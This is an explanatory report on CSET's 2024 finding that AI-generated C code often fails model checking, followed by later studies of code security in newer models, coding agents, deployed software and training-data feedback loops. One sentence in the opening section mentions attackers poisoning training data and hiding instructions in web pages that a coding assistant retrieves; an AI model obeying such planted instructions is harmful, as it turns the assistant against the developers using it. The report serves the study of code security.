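# CSET's 2024 finding that AI-generated code is often insecure, and the risks it warned of

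## CSET's test of five models in 2024

A code generation model is a language model that writes computer code, either from a request in words or by continuing existing code. By June 2023, 92% of US developers surveyed by the code-hosting site GitHub reported using AI coding tools. In November 2024, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, an issue brief by Jessica Ji, Jenny Jun, Maggie Wu and Rebecca Gelles. They gave five models the same set of programming requests and found a bug in about 48% of the code the models produced.

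Code generation models learn from very large collections of code, mostly copied from public repositories on sites such as GitHub. One such collection, The Stack, holds 6 terabytes of source files in 358 programming languages. OpenAI made Codex, the model behind the first version of GitHub Copilot, by further training GPT-3 on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub. The people who wrote this code made mistakes, and public repositories largely do not enforce secure coding or remove files with known flaws. Models trained on it therefore learn common insecure patterns too. Developers have also tended to judge their models on benchmarks such as HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that tests whether code works but not whether it is secure.

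CSET's test counted weaknesses in code, and nobody tried to attack the programs. A weakness is a type of coding mistake that can make software exploitable, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can actually exploit in a particular program. The US non-profit MITRE maintains a numbered catalogue of weakness types, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which lists out-of-bounds writing as CWE-787. A publicly known vulnerability in a specific product instead receives a number from a public register, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), according to *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*, a glossary entry from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF.

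CSET used model checking to find weaknesses in the code. This method searches mathematically, within set limits, for any input that makes a program break a stated rule, and when it finds one, it produces the input as proof. Static analysis, another method, searches code for insecure patterns without running it, which is fast but often raises false alarms, as Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024) point out in *How secure is AI-generated Code*. A dynamic security test runs the program on an attack input and records whether it behaves insecurely. This gives direct evidence, but only about the inputs tried and only for code that runs.

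The brief covers three kinds of risk, but the test dealt only with the first, which is that models may produce insecure code. Programmers may accept this code without enough checking; in one industry survey of 537 technology workers and managers, 76% thought AI code was more secure than human code. The second risk is that attackers may manipulate the models, for example by planting malicious examples in the training data or by hiding instructions in a web page that a coding assistant retrieves. The third comes from wide use of the models. For example, insecure output may end up in the training data of later models, or companies may cut the staff who review and patch code.

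### How the test worked

Earlier studies of AI-written code had used different programming languages, prompts and tools, which made their results hard to compare. Ji and colleagues held all of these constant and varied the model. They tested two general-purpose models from OpenAI, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, and three models that anyone can download: Code Llama 7B Instruct and WizardCoder 7B, both specialised for code, and the general-purpose Mistral 7B Instruct. The team used the smallest version of each downloadable model and ran them on its own virtual machines. "7B" stands for seven billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts in training, which was small even at the time. The results describe the models as they were in early 2024.

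The prompts came from LLMSecEval, a public collection of 150 requests for testing the security of AI-written code, and how they were made affects how to read the 48%. A group led by Hammond Pearce had earlier written 54 unfinished programs, three for each of 18 weaknesses on MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous, and had GitHub Copilot complete them. In *LLMSecEval*, Tony, Mutas and colleagues (2023) took the three best-ranked working completions of each program, 162 in all, and had Codex describe them in English. They then removed unusable descriptions, deleted any remarks about vulnerabilities and replaced most terms specific to one programming language. Of the 150 prompts that remained, 85 describe programs that contained a vulnerability.

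CSET used the 67 prompts derived from C programs. C leaves memory management largely to the programmer, so it allows bugs that Python's design makes unlikely.

These prompts do not sound like ordinary requests. One describes a function that copies bytes from one place in memory to another, using a 256-byte buffer described as leaving "plenty of room" for the message. This reassurance may well lead a model to leave out the length check. *From Solitary Directives to Interactive Encouragement!* (2024), a paper on prompting models for secure code, argues that LLMSecEval's low-level descriptions of code do not represent a novice developer. Ji and colleagues conceded a similar point about the average user.

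Each model received the same prompts. If a compiler could not turn the code into a runnable program, the team ran that prompt again with the same settings. The table gives the number of snippets that still could not be compiled or checked.

| Model | Parameters | Errors, first run | Errors, after rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 1 trillion (estimate) | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 175 billion | 10 | 9 |
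| Code Llama 7B Instruct | 7 billion | 15 | 13 |
| WizardCoder 7B | 7 billion | 6 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 7 billion | 22 | 12 |

The rerun made little difference except for Mistral, where ten of 22 snippets compiled on the second attempt although the set-up had not changed. Chance evidently has a large effect on the results of a single run. Code Llama produced nothing usable for five prompts even after three attempts, so its sample is 62 snippets instead of 67.

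All the snippets then went through ESBMC, the Efficient SMT-based Context-Bounded Model Checker. Researchers now based mainly in Manchester and the Brazilian state of Amazonas have developed this open-source tool since 2009, and it has won 43 awards at software verification and testing competitions, according to Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC*, a survey that its lead developer co-wrote. CSET took the idea of using it on AI-written code from Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues (2023), in *The FormAI Dataset*, who had checked a collection of 112,000 C programs by GPT-3.5-turbo in this way. ESBMC returns one of four verdicts:

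- **Verification failed:** the tool found a way to make the program break a rule. CSET counted this code as insecure.
- **Verification successful:** the tool found no broken rule. CSET counted this code as secure.
- **Error:** the code did not compile, or the tool could not process it.
- **Unknown:** the tool ran out of time or reached another limit, for example because the program contains an endless loop.

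The rules cover low-level mistakes: reading or writing outside an array, using an invalid memory address, integer overflow, division by zero, failing to release memory, and a few others. They don't cover whether the program does what the prompt requested, so a program that only prints "hello world" would pass.

### An illustration: adding 1,000

The following example is an illustration and not part of CSET's data. One LLMSecEval prompt, aimed at the weakness CWE-190 (integer overflow), describes code that reads a value from the command line and "adds 1.000 to it". Suppose a model interprets this as one thousand and writes a C program that stores the value as a 32-bit integer x, computes x + 1,000 and prints the sum. (A model that took 1.000 for a decimal might use floating-point numbers, and then there would be no integer to overflow.)

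A signed 32-bit integer can hold values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The sum fits as long as

x + 1,000 ≤ 2,147,483,647, that is, x ≤ 2,147,482,647.

The smallest input that overflows is therefore 2,147,482,648. The correct sum would be 2,147,483,648, one more than the maximum, and on an ordinary machine the result typically wraps round to −2,147,483,648. Only 1,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible inputs cause an overflow, so random testing would need more than four million attempts on average to hit one.

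A model checker does not try values one by one. It treats x as an unknown and turns the program into a set of logical conditions. Dantas and colleagues describe the procedure: unroll the program to a fixed depth of k steps, negate the safety rule, and pass the resulting formula to a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying the formula or establishes that there are none. Tihanyi and colleagues write the formula in this form:

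BMC(k) = I(s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ [¬φ(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬φ(sₖ)]

Each s is a state of the program, made up of its current position and the values of its variables. I(s₁) means that the program can start in state s₁, T(s₁, s₂) means that it can move from s₁ to s₂, and φ means that the rule holds. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". The whole formula has a solution exactly when some run within the k-step limit breaks the rule.

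In the example, the rule is "the addition does not overflow", and its negation is x + 1,000 > 2,147,483,647. The value 2,147,482,648 satisfies the negation, so it is a counterexample and the verdict is "verification failed". The solver may return any of the 1,000 overflowing values. If the programmer adds a line before the addition that rejects every x above 2,147,482,647, no value can satisfy all the conditions, and the program passes.

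A program that passes is known to follow the rules only up to the depth of the search. If it breaks a rule on the hundredth iteration of a loop, a search that stops after ten will miss it.

The example also shows that code can fail verification without having a security hole. If a user types in an enormous number, the program gives a wrong answer but harms nobody. The same addition becomes a vulnerability if, say, the program uses the sum to decide how much memory to reserve and an attacker controls the input. ESBMC reports the overflow in both cases.

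GPT-3.5 has made this mistake. Tihanyi and colleagues asked it for a small program that adds two numbers, and ESBMC found an overflow in the result. When they asked for a secure version, the model added a check that the input was a number but did not fix the overflow.

### Results

Across the five models, about 48% of the snippets failed verification and about 30% passed. ESBMC reached no verdict on the remaining 22% or so, more than half of the time because of an error. Of the snippets it could judge, about 62% (48 of every 78) were insecure by CSET's definition.

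The 48% is an average over the models, although one sentence of the brief attributes it to "each model's code sample". Ji and colleagues report that the models differed considerably. Every model produced buggy code for at least 40% of the prompts. GPT-3.5 produced the most snippets that passed, slightly more than GPT-4, while only 19% of Code Llama's code passed. WizardCoder had the most failures.

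CSET did not intend these results as a ranking, and they make a weak one. Each model was given 67 prompts, so a single snippet changes its score by 1.5 percentage points, and GPT-3.5's narrow lead over the more capable GPT-4 means little. ESBMC could also judge more of the code from some models than from others. Mistral tended to write a single function when ESBMC needed a complete program, and such a function counted as an error even if nothing was wrong with it. ESBMC reached a verdict on WizardCoder's code more often than on code from the other two small models, so WizardCoder had more chances to fail. The error counts are not entirely clear either. According to the text of the brief, GPT-4 produced more code that would not compile than GPT-3.5 did, but the appendix lists six error snippets for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-3.5.

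All five models produced similar kinds of bugs. The most common were dereference failures, buffer overflows and memory leaks. A dereference failure occurs when a program follows a pointer (a stored memory address) that leads nowhere or to memory the program should not use. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, and the excess overwrites adjacent memory. At worst, an attacker can use this to run their own code. A memory leak occurs when a program never releases memory it has reserved, which can slow or crash a system. Integer overflows like the one in the illustration were less common, although some of the prompts targeted them.

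### The "rough upper bound"

Ji and colleagues suggested treating their results as "a rough upper bound on the amount of insecure code" that models can produce with minimal intervention. This is plausible because the prompts came from scenarios that researchers had built around dangerous weaknesses, so everyday requests would probably cause fewer bugs. Three of the five models were also far smaller than those a software company would likely use. As the overflow example shows, a program can also fail verification without being exploitable.

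But other features of the test lower the figure. ESBMC has no general rules for injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a program through its input, or for missing authentication, weak cryptography or design flaws. In their 2024 study, Tihanyi and colleagues could match the bugs ESBMC finds to only six of the 25 weaknesses on MITRE's 2023 list. LLMSecEval covers 18 weaknesses from the 2021 list, so a program could contain the weakness its prompt was meant to elicit and still pass.

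The time limit also affects the results. When the same researchers ran ESBMC on a sample of 1,000 programs, 336 failed verification with a limit of one second each, and 519 failed with a limit of 500 seconds. CSET's 48% also counts every snippet without a verdict as free of bugs. If all of those snippets had bugs, the figure would be about 70%.

The 2024 study is close to a direct test of the upper bound, since it used the same checker with neutral prompts. Tihanyi and colleagues asked nine models for C programs on everyday themes, such as a QR code reader or a scientific calculator, in randomly chosen styles. After removing near-duplicates, they had 310,531 programs, and ESBMC found bugs in at least 62.07% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 51% to 67%. GPT-3.5-turbo, the best performer in CSET's test, had a rate of 65%.

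The two percentages are not strictly comparable. Tihanyi and colleagues kept only programs that compiled, whereas CSET's figure is lowered by code that didn't. They also asked for at least 50 lines, which leaves more room for mistakes, and gave the checker up to 500 seconds per program. These choices probably explain part of the gap. Even so, their prompts produced a higher rate than CSET's, although only CSET's were designed to cause bugs. This makes 48% hard to defend as even a rough upper bound. It is the rate for five particular models, 67 unusual prompts and one checker with a narrow set of rules.

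The figure also doesn't show whether the models wrote worse code than people do, because CSET didn't give the prompts to human programmers, and Tony and colleagues wrote their secure sample solutions in Python, not C. Programmers working from the same descriptions, including the one with the reassuring remark about the 256-byte buffer, would presumably have made some of the same mistakes, but it is unknown how many.

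## Whether newer models write safer code

In 2021, Hammond Pearce's group tested GitHub Copilot on 89 programming scenarios and found about 40% of the resulting programs vulnerable. CSET later based its prompts on the group's unfinished programs. In 2023, results from CyberSecEval, a set of tests from Meta, suggested that better coding models write less secure code. But CyberSecEval relies on static analysis and does not check whether the program works, so a weak model can look safe because its programs do very little. Some newer benchmarks test both whether each program works and whether it is secure.

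### Three generations of models on the same tasks

De Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) used one of these benchmarks to compare model generations in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*. They tested 32 models from seven families. Google and OpenAI keep their models private, while Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax let anyone download theirs. They chose three successive flagship models from each family, and smaller or cheaper versions where these existed. The oldest model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, dates from February 2024, about the time of CSET's test, and the newest, Gemini 3.7 Flash, from August 2026.

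The 119 tasks come from *CWEval* (2025), a benchmark by Jinjun Peng and colleagues that covers 31 types of weakness in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. The model receives part of a source file, including a comment that describes what a function should do but does not mention security, and writes the body of the function. One set of tests checks whether the function works, and another runs it on an attack input. With 100 attempts per task, the 32 models produced 380,800 programs.

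De Moura and colleagues report four measures:

- func@1 is the share of programs that work.
- func-sec@1 is the share that work and also pass the security test.
- The functionality-security gap is func@1 − func-sec@1, the share of all programs that work but are insecure.
- The conditional vulnerability rate is (p − b) / p, where p is the number of working programs and b the number that are also secure. It gives the share of working programs that are insecure.

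About 94% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs work (func@1), and 66% both work and are secure. The 28-point gap means that about 30% of its working programs (0.28 / 0.94) are vulnerable.

Its predecessor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had almost the same gap, about 31 points, but only 69% of its programs worked, so its conditional vulnerability rate was about 44%. A working program from the newer model is therefore much more likely to be secure. The gap understates this progress because a model that writes more working programs has more programs that can count towards the gap.

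Among the newest flagships, the gap ranges from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in each family's gap since its first flagship in the study. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Family | First and newest flagship | Change by middle model | Change by newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol | −20.5* | −17.5* |
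| DeepSeek | V3, V4 Pro | −1.1 | −9.4* |
| MiniMax | M2.1, M3 | +1.0 | −5.6* |
| Qwen | Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 | +0.5 | −5.0* |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5, GLM 5.2 | −1.4 | −4.6* |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, Kimi K2.7 Code | +0.5 | −3.7* |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −6.5* | −2.7 |

In every model family, the newest flagship wrote more code that was both working and secure than the first one, but none closed the gap. OpenAI made all of its progress between GPT-4o and GPT-5. GPT-5.6 Sol's gap is, if anything, slightly wider than GPT-5's.

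The team also estimated the chance that at least one of 50 attempts is secure, which shows whether a model can write a secure version at all. If only one of a model's 100 programs for a task is secure, a random 50 will include it half the time; if five are secure, the chance is 97%. On this measure, Google's gap did narrow significantly, by 10.7 points. So Gemini 3.1 Pro can often write the secure version but doesn't do so reliably, which is little help to a developer who accepts the first answer.

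Some weaknesses hardly became less common in newer models' code. In log injection, a program copies a user's text into a log without removing line breaks, so an attacker can add a line that looks like a genuine entry. Nearly all models left this vulnerability in nearly all of their working programs, although fixing it takes a single step. The same omission in web headers allows HTTP response splitting, which was almost as common. GPT-5 avoided it in more than half of its working programs, but GPT-5.6 Sol lost part of that gain.

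A few weaknesses are more common in newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never produced an integer overflow in these tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest rate among the newest models. OpenAI's newest models sometimes write code that reads outside an array, which GPT-4o never did. In another task, older flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote a plain text search. The newest ones treat the search term as a regular expression, so an attacker can tie up the program by entering a pattern that takes very long to match. These regressions may be narrow, because several weakness types have only one or two tasks.

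The programming language and its libraries also affect security. When the task was to check a signed login token, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure but only 4% of the Python ones, because the Python library requires the programmer to name the signing method. When the task was to read data in the YAML format, 80% of the working Python programs were insecure. The prompt for that task imports an unsafe loader, and most models used it. This nudges the model towards the mistake, as the "plenty of room" remark does in CSET's prompts.

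*Smarter, but Not Safer*, an earlier study by Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, reached a gloomier conclusion on the same benchmark. It followed 12 models from the GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama lines and found that the gap narrowed for GPT and Claude but not for Llama, the only line with downloadable models. For GPT, the gap fell from 36 to 14 points, close to the fall from 30 to 13 that de Moura and colleagues found. It is hard to describe models as "not safer" when their gap has shrunk by more than half. The two studies disagree mainly about downloadable models. The gap narrowed in all five downloadable families that de Moura and colleagues tested, so Llama seems to have been unrepresentative.

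Part of the improvement may not be real. CWEval appeared in January 2025, before most of these models, so their training data may include its tasks and secure solutions. That would make newer models look safer than they are on unfamiliar code.

### Coding agents on whole projects

Each CWEval task covers a single function, but developers now often give much larger jobs to coding agents, which are models that can read a project's files, run its code and revise their own work. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six such agents. The researchers took 150 known vulnerabilities in real software, removed the code around each one, and had the agents rewrite it from a description that did not mention security. Each agent did this at three scales, from a single function to a larger part of the project, typically about 2,500 lines. Hidden tests then checked whether the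 code worked and replayed an attack on it.

The agents wrote working code for 74% to 91% of the 450 tasks, but secure working code for only 16% to 25%. Claude Fable 5 did best. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working code for 89% of tasks and secure working code for 25%, a gap of 64 percentage points, compared with 13 on CWEval.

The difference comes largely from the choice of tasks. Wu and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities in large projects, with fixes that changed many files and lines. They also kept a vulnerability only if the original code failed their security test, so the programmers who first wrote that code would score zero. The 25% is therefore a poor basis for comparing agents with people.

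The agents tended to avoid some security mistakes more than others. Across all six, 34% of attempts at memory-safety tasks produced working, secure code, compared with under 1% for tasks about exposing information. A careful programmer routinely checks the length of a buffer, but which data a web page may reveal depends on a policy that nobody had told the agents about. Some of the information-exposure failures are therefore arguably due to the task description.

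In one task, Kimi-K3 rebuilt a service that imports YAML files and wrote 33 checks of its own. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it used a loader that lets an uploaded file create arbitrary objects in the program. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe loader for the same task.

Wu and colleagues then reran four of the agents with one added sentence asking for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The share of code that was both working and secure rose by 16 to 22 points for three of them and by 1 point for DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 46%. Agents can evidently write safer code than they do by default, but even with the reminder, most tasks still ended in insecure code. Most of the team works at Alibaba, whose Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and descriptions. Qwen3.8-Max was also one of the six agents tested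 and ranked near the middle.

The available figures for still newer models come from companies that sell security products. For an October update, one of these companies, Veracode, gave 18 models ordinary requests and checked their code for four kinds of flaw. According to the summary in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026), the average pass rate rose from 56% to 62%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. GPT-5.5 had led Veracode's previous report, *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding* (2026), with 68%.

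Scores for SQL injection and weak cryptography stayed flat, and cross-site scripting (running an attacker's script in another user's browser) rose only from 15% to 18%. Nearly all of the gain must therefore have come from the fourth flaw, log injection. If so, the newest models may be starting to fix the weakness that de Moura and colleagues found almost everywhere. But as Vonk notes, Veracode did not say how many tasks each category contains, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

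*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026), a study paid for by the security company Checkmarx, tested four slightly older models. It found that 83% to 95% of answers worked but only 24% to 36% were also secure, which is more like the agent results.

### Why the percentages do not form a trend

Two other 2026 studies used methods closer to CSET's, and both report figures above its 48%. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) gave seven tools the 81 Python prompts from LLMSecEval, the collection CSET took its C prompts from. Depending on the tool, 73% to 90% of the snippets had at least one vulnerability. The tools included GPT-4o and Claude 3, which were old when the study appeared, so the study can't show that AI-generated code has become worse since 2024.

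The higher figure is probably due more to the checks. Morkonda and colleagues searched every snippet for 12 weaknesses, most of which are typical of web applications and not covered by the rules of CSET's checker. About a quarter of their 995 findings came from one setting, the debug mode of the web framework Flask, which is useful in testing but dangerous on a public server. Another 44% depend on GPT-4o's judgement. The team used it to look for six of the weaknesses, and it was also one of the tools being tested.

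Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, gave seven models 500 security-sensitive prompts each and found a vulnerability in 55.8% of the 3,500 programs. Their checker, which like CSET's uses a solver, found an input that breaks a rule for each of 1,055 programs (30% of the total). The other flagged programs only matched a suspicious pattern.

In a typical finding, a program reserves memory for n integers of four bytes each. If n is 1,073,741,825, the program needs 4,294,967,300 bytes, but in 32-bit arithmetic this number wraps round to 4. The program then reserves four bytes and writes far beyond them. Not every such finding is exploitable, because the solver's formula assumes 32-bit arithmetic and the same product would normally fit on a 64-bit machine. Blain and Noiseux, who founded the company that makes the checker, built test attacks for seven of their findings, and six worked.

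| Study | Prompts | Languages | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 67, built around dangerous weaknesses | C | Model checking | About 48% of all snippets failed |
| Morkonda and colleagues | 81, from the same collection | Python | Static analysis and GPT-4o | 73–90% of snippets had a vulnerability |
| Blain and Noiseux | 500, security-sensitive | Mainly C and Python | Patterns and a solver | 55.8% of programs had a vulnerability |
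| de Moura and colleagues | 119 single functions | Five | Attack input | 13–28% of programs worked but were insecure (newest flagships) |
| Wu and colleagues | 450 tasks from known vulnerabilities | Seven | Replayed attack | 16–25% of tasks had working, secure code |

The rows differ in nearly everything that affects the result, including the denominator. CSET counted snippets that would not compile, while a conditional vulnerability rate covers only working programs. The choice of checker alone can change a figure severalfold. In an earlier study of Copilot's code that de Moura and colleagues cite, the static analysis tool CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples, while people reading the same samples found it in 74%.

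Prompts also have a large effect. In *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) wrote requests that were vague, left out the setting or asked for something unsafe. Each of the eight models they tested, including GPT-5, produced vulnerable code more than 56% of the time. Adding specific security advice cut the rate by 37% to 45%. In a smaller test by Blain and Noiseux, a general instruction to write secure code lowered the rate by only four percentage points.

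Only comparisons within one test are much use for judging change over time, and de Moura and colleagues' results suggest real but uneven improvement. To find out how newer models compare with CSET's 48% figure, someone would have to run the same 67 prompts through them and use the same checker.

### AI-written code in deployed software

Benchmarks leave out the reviewers and tests that may catch a flaw before release. Researchers at Georgia Tech therefore search public security advisories for vulnerabilities that AI-written code introduced. Their site, *Vibe Security Radar*, lists 78 such cases, 43 of high or critical severity, among 46,831 advisories between May 2025 and 24 March 2026. The monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

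The researchers count a case only if they find clear evidence of an AI tool, and many developers leave none, so 0.17% (78 divided by 46,831) is not the share of vulnerabilities that AI caused. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao of the project gives the example of OpenClaw, a program that appears to be largely AI-written. It has more than 300 advisories, but the team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20.

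The rise is equally hard to interpret. Models may be writing worse code, developers may be using them more, or researchers may be searching harder for vulnerabilities. Searching can have a large effect. Emberson (2026) reports in *Disclosed CVEs* that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how much deployed code AI wrote. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million code repositories, can give only a lower bound for that amount too.

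*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) compares changes that agents and people made to software projects. Per line of code, agents' changes introduced 1.14 times as many security warnings from a static analysis tool as people's did, and 1.51 times as many severe ones. Agent code was also 1.2 times as likely to receive a later security fix, but the margin of error runs from 0.82 to 1.75, so the true likelihood could be lower or higher than for human code.

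Other comparisons are mixed. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found hardcoded passwords or keys in 0.9% of the changes proposed by agents and 2.2% of those proposed by people, although Claude Code's rate was 3.3%. A study by Chong and colleagues, summarised in Livshits's *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026), found that GPT-4o's solutions to matched programming problems in C had 7% to 11% more security issues than human ones. These differences are small compared with the variation between benchmarks.

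Matched problems are rare, however, and in real projects agents and people do different work. The repository census found that AI-written changes preceded human bug fixes less often than chance would predict. The most likely explanation is that developers mostly gave agents bug fixes and maintenance. Undetected AI code is also counted as human, which makes the two groups look more alike. If agents do introduce more flaws per line, the true ratio is probably somewhat higher than 1.14.

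## Insecure code as training data for later models

CSET tested code that models wrote in 2024 and was more tentative about later models. Ji and colleagues wrote that there "may be potential negative feedback loops", in which insecure code from AI tools ends up in open-source repositories, developers train future models on it, and those models become more insecure. They added that such a loop could be hard to trace and measure without transparency about training data. They also said the effect of AI-written code on future models was unknown.

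For this training-data loop to make models less secure, four things have to happen:

- People publish a lot of AI-written code.
- Companies collect it for training without removing its flaws.
- Training on flawed code makes a model's output more flawed.
- The effect grows from one generation of models to the next.

The evidence is strong at the top of this list and thin at the bottom.

### How much public code AI writes

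Estimates of how much code AI writes vary widely because many developers don't label AI-written code. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) used a classifier trained to tell human-written Python functions from AI-written ones. The human training examples included functions from 2018, before capable code generation models existed, and the AI examples did much the same things. By this estimate, AI wrote over 30% of the Python functions that US GitHub users contributed by the end of 2024, and 23% to 24% in Germany and France.

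Counts of labelled code are much lower. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 repositories behind the most widely used software packages. Developers declared AI involvement in 2.93% of the changes they made in the year to 29 July 2026. The monthly share rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. These figures are minimums, and the projects probably review changes more carefully than most.

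Other counts cover pull requests, which are proposals to change a project. Amplifying (2026), a research site that tracks coding agents, found signs of an agent in 17.8% of 1,990 recent public pull requests. GitHub's own figure is higher, with agents writing the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). But a project may reject a pull request, and a count of requests does not show how many lines of code AI wrote.

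All of these figures describe new code. A training set also contains decades of older, human-written code, so its AI-written share is probably still well below that of newly published code.

### Known flaws in a public training set

Companies rarely disclose their training data, so researchers study public collections. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) examined The Stack v2, the 2024 successor to the collection described in CSET's brief. They focused on its most heavily cleaned version, about 87 million files. For each file, they searched an archive of nearly all public projects for a later version. If the developer's note on the change cited a CVE number, they treated the older file as vulnerable.

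They found 19,944 such files, and the notes cited 6,947 different CVEs. That is only about 0.02% of the files, but the method misses every unreported flaw and every fix whose note gives no CVE number. It can also count a harmless file that a developer changed along with the vulnerable one.

Jahanshahi and Mockus found a median date of June 2020 across updates of all kinds, so many fixes were available years before the dataset appeared, and people wrote most of the flawed code. The study shows that known vulnerabilities remain after cleaning, but it provides little evidence about those in AI-written code. A filter based on CVEs would probably catch even fewer vulnerabilities in AI-written code, since a small program that someone builds with an agent is unlikely ever to receive a CVE number.

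### What training on flawed code does

*Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested whether flawed training code causes flawed output. The team started with 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack, each with a description. Semgrep, a static analysis tool, flagged quality issues in 4.98% of the functions. The team then fine-tuned (further trained) one copy of DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, a small code generation model, on the full set and another on a cleaned set, which excluded the flagged functions and those with syntax errors. Both copies and the original model then wrote the same 551,641 functions.

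| | Original model | Fine-tuned on full set | Fine-tuned on cleaned set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with a quality issue | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Total issues | 62,715 | 73,251 | 22,466 |
| Security issues (calculated from shares) | about 5,150 | about 5,030 | about 2,760 |
| HumanEval problems solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |

Cleaning the data cut the share of flawed functions by almost two-thirds and had no significant effect on correctness. But most of the issues were unrelated to security, and about two-thirds of the reduction came from maintainability issues, such as a method call without its parentheses. Security issues fell by 45%.

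Some of the security issues are minor. When prompted for a function that hashes a vehicle's listing number, the model trained on the full set used MD5, an outdated algorithm, while the one trained on the cleaned set used SHA-256. MD5 is unsafe for digital signatures but probably harmless for labeling a car advertisement.

The experiment shows that removing flawed code makes output safer. It gives less support to the idea that adding flawed code makes output worse, because fine-tuning on the full set left roughly as many security issues as in the original model. The team also used Semgrep both to clean the data and to grade the output, so the effect on flaws that Semgrep can't detect is unknown. Two of the researchers manually checked 400 of the flaws it reported and confirmed that about 98% were real.

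*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 114 papers on flaws in training data and generated code, found few experiments like this, in which one property of the data changes while the model stays the same. In a related experiment, Cotroneo and colleagues put different amounts of vulnerable code into training sets of fewer than 700 functions. According to a summary by Improta and colleagues, the rate of vulnerable output grew more than linearly.

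### An illustration: how far the loop could rise

The following calculation is an illustration based on Improta and colleagues' figures, not one of their results. Let t be the percentage of flawed functions in the training set and r the percentage in the model's output. The experiment gives two points: r = 2.16 when t = 0, and r = 5.85 when t = 4.98. The straight line through them is

r = 2.16 + 0.741 × t

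where 0.741 is (5.85 − 2.16) / 4.98. Now suppose that a share s of the next model's training code comes from the previous model and the rest from people, whose code stays at 4.98%. Then

t = (1 − s) × 4.98 + s × (previous r)

For s = 0.3, the second model's training set has 0.7 × 4.98 + 0.3 × 5.85 = 5.24% flawed functions, and its output has 2.16 + 0.741 × 5.24 = 6.04%. Repeating the calculation gives these output rates:

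| Model | s = 0.3 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First (human code only) | 5.85% | 5.85% |
| Second | 6.04% | 6.49% |
| Third | 6.09% | 6.97% |
| Fourth | 6.10% | 7.33% |
| Level at which the loop settles | 6.1% | 8.3% |

The rate rises and then levels off, because only a fraction of each increase, 0.741 × s, carries over to the next model. That fraction is 22% for s = 0.3 and 74% for s = 1. The rate would keep climbing only if the fraction reached 100%.

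This calculation is not a forecast. It assumes a straight-line relationship, which two data points can't confirm, and Cotroneo and colleagues' result suggests that the relationship may be steeper. It also assumes that DeepSeek-Coder's earlier training stays the same. That training, on 2 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), may well explain much of the 2.16% that remained after cleaning. In a real loop, AI-written code would enter the earlier training too, so the 2.16% could rise.

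### Models retrained on their own code

When a model trains repeatedly on its own output, errors can build up and rare patterns can disappear, which researchers call model collapse. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) observed signs of it in code generation, where perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from one model generation to the next.

In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) ran a more detailed test on four small models. In each of five rounds, the model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers trained the model further on those. They compared three approaches: no filter, fixed checks such as whether a program compiles, and self-review, in which the model scores its own code. The table shows how often the models solved problems from HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval. For fixed checks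 and self-review, it gives the version that scored best after five rounds.

| Model | Start | No filter | Fixed check | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder 1.1B | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
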